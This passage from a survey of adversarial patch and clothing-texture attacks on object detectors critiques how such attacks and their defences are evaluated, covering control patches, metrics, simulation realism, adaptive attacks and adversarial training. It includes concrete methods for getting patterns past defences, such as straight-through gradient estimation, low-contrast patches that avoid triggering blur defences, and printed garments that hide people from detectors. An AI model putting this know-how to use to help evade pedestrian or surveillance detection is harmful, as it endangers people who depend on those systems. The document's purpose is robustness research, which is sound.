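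- Tuned baselines. The superpixel sweep by Bagley and colleagues covered 216 combinations of settings. If all 216 patches were equally strong, the best measured score would still be about 2.8 standard deviations better than the average. *AdvSerial* used ready-made patches from earlier attacks, mostly designed for frontal views, in a test with high-mounted cameras. The baseline must also be the right one, and in T-SEA's YOLOv5 ablation it may not have been.
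- Repeated runs from different random starts. Testing one pattern on more photographs gives a better estimate for that pattern but says nothing about how the next run would turn out.
- Held-out images, both for the final test and for choosing settings. Cao and colleagues chose their padding probability because it gave the best overall transfer, which is also what their main results measure. A separate set of images for that choice would avoid flattering the method.

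### Control patches

A control patch shows how much of an attack's effect could come from occlusion alone. In the digital tests by Wu and colleagues, the optimised patch lowered YOLOv2's AP by 53 points, and the grey patch lowered it by about 16. In the black-box test on Faster R-CNN, the optimised patch lowered AP by 61 points and the grey patch by 32, just over half as much. Black-box attacks are usually weaker, so occlusion tends to account for a larger share of their apparent effect.

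The choice of control matters too. Random noise was weaker than grey on all eight detectors in this test. If noise had been the only control, optimisation would have seemed to contribute 4 points more on YOLOv2 and 10 points more on Faster R-CNN. Wu and colleagues also searched for the plain colour most effective against YOLOv2, but it did no better than grey.

Controls were even more important when they tested whether a patch for one kind of object works on others:

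| AP for | No patch | Grey | Optimised to hide people | Optimised to hide horses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | 77.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Horses | 84.5 | 22.7 | 8.3 | 27.9 |
| People | 83.3 | 35.8 | 5.5 | 16.0 |
| Televisions | 75.4 | 61.8 | 12.4 | 35.3 |

Almost any patch of the size tested hides an aeroplane, so the aeroplane results cannot show whether optimisation helped. Without the grey patch for comparison, they would look like very strong transfer. The horse patch did worse than the grey patch on horses, though it did better on people and televisions.

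A random texture is the equivalent control for a whole object. Phute and colleagues optimised a texture for a simulated car and found that it reduced DETR's AP to 0.00 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in all nine kinds of weather and light, which they call weather-invariant suppression. But a random texture also reduced AP to 0.00 at night and in one of the three fogs, and to 0.10 or less in three other conditions. Optimisation clearly made a large difference only in the remaining four. When the camera flew over the car, AP was 0.78 with the optimised texture and 0.64 with the random one, so optimisation apparently made the texture less effective from that view.

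### How the metric changes the answer

AP also falls when boxes are misplaced, so Cao and colleagues count an image as a success only if at least one person in it has no overlapping box. They call this measure the practical attack success rate (PASR). Here are some of their results on Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets. All the optimised patches used YOLOv2 as the surrogate.

| Patch | AP (lower is stronger) | ASR | PASR |
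|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.50 | 17.04% | 23.07% |
| Adv-Tshirt | 62.86 | 36.50% | 44.91% |
| T-SEA | 53.39 | 32.41% | 26.03% |
| Cao and colleagues | 27.00 | 52.55% | 47.46% |

T-SEA is clearly stronger than Adv-Tshirt when measured by AP, but much weaker when measured by PASR, where it beats a random patch by only 3 points. Cao and colleagues' own patch lowers AP by 36 points more than Adv-Tshirt does, but its PASR is less than 3 points higher. An ablation scored by AP could therefore favour a component that mainly breaks detections into fragments.

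PASR's rule for boxes is strict, but its rule for people is lenient, because one missed person makes the whole image a success. If a patch hides each person with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, PASR is 20% for images with one person and 67% for images with five ($1 - 0.8^5$). This leniency explains how Adv-Tshirt's PASR can be higher than its ASR. Cao and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that it is already dangerous for a car to miss a single pedestrian. But the share of individual people with no overlapping box would be easier to interpret when comparing optimisation choices.

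ASR depends heavily on its thresholds. In *AdvSerial*, a plain white patch counted as a successful attack on YOLOv2 in 16.95% of cases when a correct box needed an IoU of 0.5, and in 98.86% when it needed 0.9. The optimised texture reached 99.43% at 0.9, so the metric could hardly distinguish the two. The confidence threshold also matters. *AdvSerial* counted 392 of 525 real photographs as successes because the detector's confidence was below 0.5. The average confidence over all 525 was 0.39, so a threshold of 0.3 would probably have turned many of those successes into failures.

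Detectors miss some people even without an attack. On a benchmark of simulated scenes, *AdvSerial* reports an "ASR" of 5.56% in sunshine and 30.56% at night for people in ordinary clothes. With the texture optimised on YOLOv2, the figures were 41.67% and 79.17%. If everyone missed in ordinary clothes was also missed with the texture, the texture hid about 38% of the others in sunshine and 70% at night. It still worked better at night, but the raw figures exaggerate its effect in both conditions. Phute and colleagues used AP for this reason.

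Another common solution is to treat the detector's output on the clean image as the correct answer. Suppose there are 100 people, the detector finds 80 without a patch, and it finds 20 of those 80 with one. Recall falls from 80% to 20% when measured against human labels, but from 100% to 25% when measured against the detector's own output. The same attack produces a drop of 60 points or 75 depending on the reference, so figures from papers that use different references are not comparable. Using the detector's output also counts its mistakes as correct. If it reports a lamp post as a person on the clean image, removing that false detection counts as a success for the patch.

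### Realistic and simple simulation

A digital ablation can also mislead if its images are too simple. In *REAP* (2023), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built a benchmark from photographs of 14,651 real road signs. They worked out each sign's perspective from four points on its outline and its lighting from its brightest and darkest areas. The benchmark then warps a patch to match the sign and changes the patch's colours from $P$ to $\alpha P + \beta$, where $\alpha$ adjusts the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness.

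They compared this with a simpler test, common in earlier work, that pastes a drawing of a sign, rotated by up to 15 degrees, at a random place on a background photograph. The attack was meant to make the detector miss or mislabel the sign. They calculated its attack success rate (ASR) only over signs that the detector had found without a patch. YOLOF is a one-stage detector, and DINO is transformer-based.

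| Patch size | Faster R-CNN, simple / realistic | YOLOF, simple / realistic | DINO, simple / realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 38.9% | 56.9% / 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 88.3% / 56.1% | 91.1% / 52.8% | 72.6% / 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% / 82.0% | 100.0% / 86.1% | 96.4% / 83.5% |

The simple test overestimated the attack's effectiveness every time, by up to 50 points. Because the error varied, it also distorted comparisons. With the smallest patch, the simple test showed YOLOF as 15 points easier to fool than Faster R-CNN, while the realistic test showed no difference. The two tests also ranked the sign types differently.

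The simple test differed in more than rendering, because it also used drawings of signs and separately optimised patches. Hingun and colleagues therefore varied lighting and perspective in isolation. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised ASR by 14 points on Faster R-CNN and 23 on YOLOF, while simplifying the perspective had a smaller effect. They also added random colour changes or noise during optimisation, as EOT does, but this had almost no effect. Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of signs without these changes and between 15.4% and 16.1% with them.

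Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less of a threat to road signs than earlier work suggested. They may have reached this conclusion partly because their attacks were weak, since they optimised each patch on only 50 images in the comparison above and on five in the main benchmark. They checked the rendering against 44 pairs of photographs of signs with and without a printed patch, but they measured only errors in the patch's corners and colours, not whether the printed patches fooled a detector.

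### Screens, simulators and printed trials

Bagley and colleagues' tests with a screen and cardboard cut-outs come closest to a controlled physical ablation, because only the pattern changes between tests. The group repeated the test at up to 45 degrees to either side. Using a screen avoids reprinting, but it leaves out the printer's colours and the folds of cloth, and the screen gives off its own light. When the group tested real people, they could only roughly repeat each pose, so they did not compare the scores frame by frame.

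Simulators offer the most control. ALLUDE, the system by Phute and colleagues, provides 5,400 combinations of conditions and attack algorithms, and it renders the adversarial pattern as part of the scene. Many earlier tests rendered a green placeholder and pasted the pattern over it, so the scene's lighting did not affect the pattern, and its position could shift by a few pixels between frames.

The group chose its sample of 100 combinations so that each option for each factor appeared about equally often. Such a sample can estimate the average effect of a factor with far fewer trials than a full factorial, but it is too sparse to measure interactions, such as whether one attack algorithm works better specifically in fog. The type of object had the largest effect, with success in all 8 trials on traffic lights but only 1 of 10 on pedestrians. However, each object always appeared in the same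 scene, so some of that effect may be due to the scene. Simulators also do not include the real printer and camera.

Printed trials include all the physical effects, but they are slow and hard to repeat. Cao and colleagues used the same road, car, camera and pedestrian for all their recordings and still could not keep the light and positions exactly the same. Printed trials also need about 385 independent photographs of each pattern to distinguish reliably between success rates of 50% and 60%. Wu and colleagues took 60 of each poster, at only 15 locations.

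### Optimisation choices in printed trials

Researchers seem to rarely test individual optimisation choices in printed trials. Wu and colleagues did the most such testing, printing versions of their YOLOv2 patch that differed in the random changes, the simulated cloth or the training photographs. The version optimised on INRIA instead of COCO had a high success rate on YOLOv2 but transferred less well to other detectors. INRIA is also much smaller than COCO, so either the number or the kind of photographs could be responsible. Cheng, Hu and colleagues also printed three versions of their Full Distance Attack.

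Other papers usually ablate components digitally, then compare complete methods physically. *AdvSerial* tested clothing from four complete attacks in six kinds of movement, and Cao and colleagues drove towards patches from four complete attacks, but neither physical trial tested an attack with one component removed.

Omitting weak results may make the evidence look better than it is. Bagley and colleagues ran physical black-box tests of their superpixel patches but left out the results because the patches had not transferred well enough. Those results would have helped show whether the advantage superpixels have on other detectors in digital tests also holds in physical ones.

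## How attack optimisation affects tests of defences

Researchers usually test a defence by adding it to a detector, applying an optimised adversarial pattern and measuring how much average precision (AP) the detector retains. A weak pattern leaves AP high even if the defence does nothing, so the result depends on how well the researchers optimised the pattern.

Let $P$ be the set of patterns an attacker could use, and $A(p)$ the AP of the defended detector under pattern $p$. The defence is only as good as the lowest value of $A(p)$. A test finds one pattern $\hat{p}$, and

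$$A(\hat{p}) \ge \min_{p \in P} A(p).$$

The AP measured under attack is an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack can lower it. A failed attack does not prove that no better one exists. Certified defences instead prove a lower bound, which holds for patches of a stated size and number.

Defence designers often overestimate how well their defences work for this reason. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the designers had tried to attack each one with full knowledge of how it worked.

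### Whether real attackers optimise well

Real attackers may also optimise badly. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* points to a gap between what patch attacks achieve in controlled settings and what is feasible against deployed detectors. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* describes an attacker as weaker but more realistic if they do not know the defence.

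If a shop keeps its defence secret, testing the defence against published adversarial patterns gives a fair estimate of how often that particular system will fail in the near future, because those are the patterns the shop mostly has to worry about.

Testing against a typical attacker does not help to show that a defence is robust or to choose between two defences. If a defence's code is public, attackers have everything they need to optimise against it. Patterns are also easy to copy. Once one skilled person has published a file, anyone can print it, so the best attacker matters more than the typical one.

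### Putting the defence inside the optimisation

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that somebody constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of it. For a defence $h$ that cleans the image before the detector $f$ receives it, the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{det}}\big( f( h( R_\theta(I, g(z)) ) ) \big).$$

The gradient now has to pass through the defence $h$ as well. Blurring is differentiable, but a step such as "erase this region if its score exceeds a threshold" has no useful gradient. The attacker can then use a straight-through estimator, which runs the real defence in the forward pass but backpropagates as if the defence had left its input unchanged. Alternatively, the attacker can penalise whatever triggers the defence, or restrict the pattern so that the defence is never triggered.

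ASD, the spectral defence in the 2026 study, shows how much this choice matters. It measures the strength of detail at several scales and blurs regions where it is unusually strong. The researchers attacked it in four ways with the 2019 type of patch, on both an ordinary Faster R-CNN and one trained with adversarial noise. Without any defence, the ordinary detector scored 36.99 AP.

| Attack | ASD | ASD with the adversarially trained detector |
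|---|---|---|
| Optimised without the defence | 83.75 | 93.21 |
| Gradient through the defence | 71.68 | 90.04 |
| Added penalty on strong detail | 71.85 | 88.00 |
| Colours limited to a narrow range | 58.78 | 92.71 |

On the ordinary detector, ASD seems to recover 47 points of AP against the non-adaptive patch but only 22 against the strongest attack.

The strongest attack on ASD alone was also the most restricted, keeping every colour value within 0.17/2 of mid-grey so that the detail stayed too weak to trigger the blur. The direct attack could use any colour, so it could have found the same pattern, but its search failed and its result was 13 points worse. A tester who had stopped there would have credited those 13 points to the defence. The search probably failed because the blur applies only above a threshold. The direct attack gets a gradient through the blur, but that gradient does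 not indicate that lower contrast would avoid the blur altogether.

Against the adversarially trained detector, limiting the colours was the least effective of the three adaptive attacks, presumably because adversarial training protects well against low-contrast patterns. Tramèr and colleagues likewise found that no single strategy worked against all thirteen defences they tested.

### The 2025 benchmark of patch defences

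*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared nine empirical defences and two certified ones, using 94 patches from 13 attacks on 11 detectors. In the tests of hiding attacks, the detectors averaged an AP of 92.70 when no patch was present.

| Defence | What it looks for | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.74 | |
| NutNet | content that a network trained on clean images cannot rebuild | 76.53 | 55.79 |
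| PAD | regions that differ from their surroundings | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | patches, using a detector trained on them | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| LGS | sharp changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| SAC | patches, using a segmentation network trained on them | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | regions with irregular, high-entropy content | 58.85 | 18.96 |

The top three defences perform almost equally on average, but their worst-case results differ by up to 15 points. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, and it did worse than several other defences on photographs of printed patches because it tended to misidentify people as patches.

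The benchmark's designers call this a worst-case test, but they optimised the patches on undefended detectors, so the table covers only non-adaptive attacks. Even among those, the lowest values apparently come from only the eight attacks that the researchers ran on all 11 detectors. In a supplementary test, the patch design of Wu and colleagues lowered SAC's AP to 4.17, compared with 20.62 in the table.

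Judging a defence by the AP points it recovers can make a weak attack look like a strong one. The benchmark also reports that natural-looking patches evade defences, and NAPGuard raised AP by only 7.78 points against a GAN picture, compared with 42.64 against T-SEA. However, the GAN picture had left the undefended detectors with an AP of 73.48, so there was much less to recover. With NAPGuard, AP was 81.26 for the GAN picture and 79.21 for T-SEA. Across six defences and two kinds of natural patch, the defended detectors did better against the natural patch than against T-SEA in 11 of 12 comparisons.

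In separate adaptive tests, the researchers bypassed many of the defences, SAC especially easily, but PAD stayed relatively robust. They attribute PAD's robustness to its large segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to obtain, so they attacked it only indirectly, by making the patch resemble its surroundings. PAD's result may reflect the weakness of that attack more than the strength of the defence. A straight-through estimator, or a gradient-free search like the one by Lapid and colleagues, would be a better test.

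For five other defences, the benchmark reused adaptive attacks from the papers that proposed the defences. The thirteen failures that Tramèr and colleagues documented are a good reason not to rely on those attacks.

### Full-garment textures against patch defences

Most of these defences assume that the adversarial region is fairly small. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested that assumption on FNC, which limits unusually large activations inside the network. They stored the pattern at 300 × 300 pixels throughout and enlarged only the area it covered. At the usual size, the defended Faster R-CNN kept an AP above 53, compared with 37.30 without the defence. When they made the patch 1.5 times as wide and optimised it against FNC, the defence no longer helped. Patches optimised without FNC left AP above 60 at every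 size, so a non-adaptive test would have missed this failure.

The group then optimised a texture for a shirt and trousers with a 3D renderer, using free pixels and a TV penalty. They tested nine defences on Faster R-CNN. A texture optimised on the undefended detector reduced AP to 5.32 or less with seven of them, to 7.59 with FNC, and to 62.65 with adversarial training. When the optimisation included the defence, AP fell to 0.91 with FNC and 5.97 with adversarial training.

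A texture optimised against one defence can be weaker against another, so the group also optimised a texture jointly against the undefended detector, the adversarially trained detector and the detector with FNC. They printed and tailored the textures and filmed two people turning in a circle 4 metres from the camera. Each cell below gives the digital AP, then the physical success rate. A strong attack has a low AP and a high success rate.

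| Detector | Texture for the undefended detector | Texture for the adversarially trained detector | Texture for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.03 / 96.09% | 4.40 / 67.97% | 0.19 / 96.09% |
| Adversarially trained | 62.65 / 5.47% | 5.97 / 76.56% | 11.08 / 64.84% |
| FNC | 7.59 / 95.31% | 22.30 / 46.88% | 3.71 / 98.44% |
| LGS | 0.87 / 28.12% | 7.09 / 78.91% | 1.19 / 82.81% |
| IDBD | 1.72 / 25.00% | 5.05 / 50.78% | 0.76 / 69.53% |
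| Jedi | 5.32 / 78.91% | 24.18 / 83.59% | 17.24 / 87.50% |

The joint texture succeeded in at least 64.84% of frames against every defence, including seven that were not used to optimise it. It was weaker than a dedicated texture against the adversarially trained detector, but it kept digital AP at or below 17.24 for every defence.

LGS and IDBD looked useless against the first texture in the digital test, but they stopped the printed version in about three quarters of frames. Physical effects had weakened the printed attack, and the joint texture largely overcame those effects. A physical trial using only clothes printed with the first texture would have made both defences look fairly good.

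For SAC and NAPGuard, the physical success rates were identical to those for the undefended detector with every set of clothes, probably because neither defence ever detected the fabric as a patch. All the percentages are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each was calculated from 128 frames. Only two people appear in the frames, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

### Training a detector on patches

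Adversarial training puts the attack inside the detector's own training. With weights $w$, training loss $L$ and correct labels $y$, it solves

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ \max_{\delta}\, L\big(f_w(x + \delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

Computing the inner maximum means running an attack, which can take a great deal of computation. One earlier method for image classifiers tries $t$ positions in each of $k$ attack steps for each of $n$ objects. For a picture of five people, with ten steps and four positions, this takes $5 \times 10 \times (1+4) = 250$ passes through the network for each weight update.

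In *PBCAT* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues use a single backward pass to compute the gradients for both the detector's weights and the perturbation, then update both. They repeat each batch eight times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and shorten the training schedule to compensate. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for adversarial training on faint noise alone. The method also needs a backbone that has already had adversarial training. No such backbone was available for YOLO, so they did not test the method on it.

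PBCAT places a patch at random inside a person's or object's box, because a fixed position would reveal where the box is. It divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It also adds noise of at most 4/255 per pixel to the whole image. The table gives AP for people, with every attack optimised against the detector being tested.

| Training of Faster R-CNN | No attack | 2019 patch | Tiled texture | Camouflage texture |
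|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches alone did not help even against patches, where the detector's AP was 35.4. Adding the noise raised AP to 72.8, and selecting squares by gradient raised it to 77.6. Doubling the width of the training patches made the detector less robust, possibly because they hid too much of each object.

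PBCAT clearly outperforms its predecessors in these tests, but both textures are restricted. The camouflage attack uses the same 3D pipeline as Zhang and colleagues' clothes, but with limits on colours and shapes. It left the detector trained on faint noise with an AP of 39.6. Without those limits, Zhang and colleagues reduced AP to 5.97 on what is apparently the same released model. PBCAT's AP of 56.4 could fall in the same way, but Li and colleagues did not run that test. The spectral-defence study did not run it either, and states that no unconstrained texture attack exists, although its lead author had published one the year before.

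### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

After a detector is hardened, a new patch can be optimised against it and then used for further training. Bayer and colleagues repeated this cycle over several rounds with YOLOv10. They optimised a first-order patch against the original detector, trained a first-order detector on that patch, optimised a second-order patch against the first-order detector, and so on. They added one or three new patches per round and either kept or dropped the patches from earlier rounds. For testing, they optimised four more patches per round that were not used to train any detector.

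When each training round used one new patch and no earlier ones, every hardened detector resisted first-order patches better than the original detector did. But averaged over all pairs of patch and detector, the patches still lowered AP by 0.10 compared with plain grey patches, which left it at about 0.52. With three new patches per round, each detector resisted patches from its own round well, but the next detector resisted them less well. Keeping the earlier patches in the training set removed this forgetting. Later detectors were more robust on average, but new patches still reduced their performance.

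The group also tested the patches on 21 ordinary YOLO detectors. When training dropped the earlier patches, second-order patches transferred much better than first-order ones, though patches from later rounds lost some of that advantage. A hardened detector may therefore be a useful surrogate even for attacking undefended detectors.

The attack settings stayed the same in every round. Attacking a hardened detector may require a different learning rate or a longer run, so some of the apparent gain in robustness could come from a less successful search. Checking this would be slow, because three training patches and four test patches already take about 24 hours per round.

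### Which attack settings to vary

A tester should first consider whether the optimisation includes the defence, since including it lowered the adversarially trained detector's AP from 62.65 to 5.97 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. If the optimisation does include the defence, the tester should also try more than one way of getting a gradient past it. For a defence that makes random choices, this means averaging the gradient over several runs, as EOT does over viewing conditions.

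A test of a patch defence should also include patches larger than the defence's designers expected and at least one full-garment texture whose pixels are optimised without colour or style constraints. Attacks limited to a camouflage palette or a natural look are worth adding if the real attacker needs to be inconspicuous, but they are a poor choice for the worst case.

Testers should tune the learning rate, number of steps and random start separately for each defence, because settings that work on the undefended detector may fail on a hardened one. Restricted attacks offer an easy check on this tuning. If a restricted attack beats a freer one that could have produced the same pattern, testers should optimise the freer attack further before treating its result as evidence for the defence.

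Finally, a tester who runs several attacks has to decide how to combine their results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends taking the most effective attack for each image and then averaging. This suits digital attacks, which can differ from image to image, but someone wearing a printed shirt cannot change it between frames. If two patterns each hide a person in a different half of the images, the per-image rule gives a success rate of 100%, while either shirt alone would achieve 50%. For printed patterns, the success rate of the strongest single pattern is a fairer measure.
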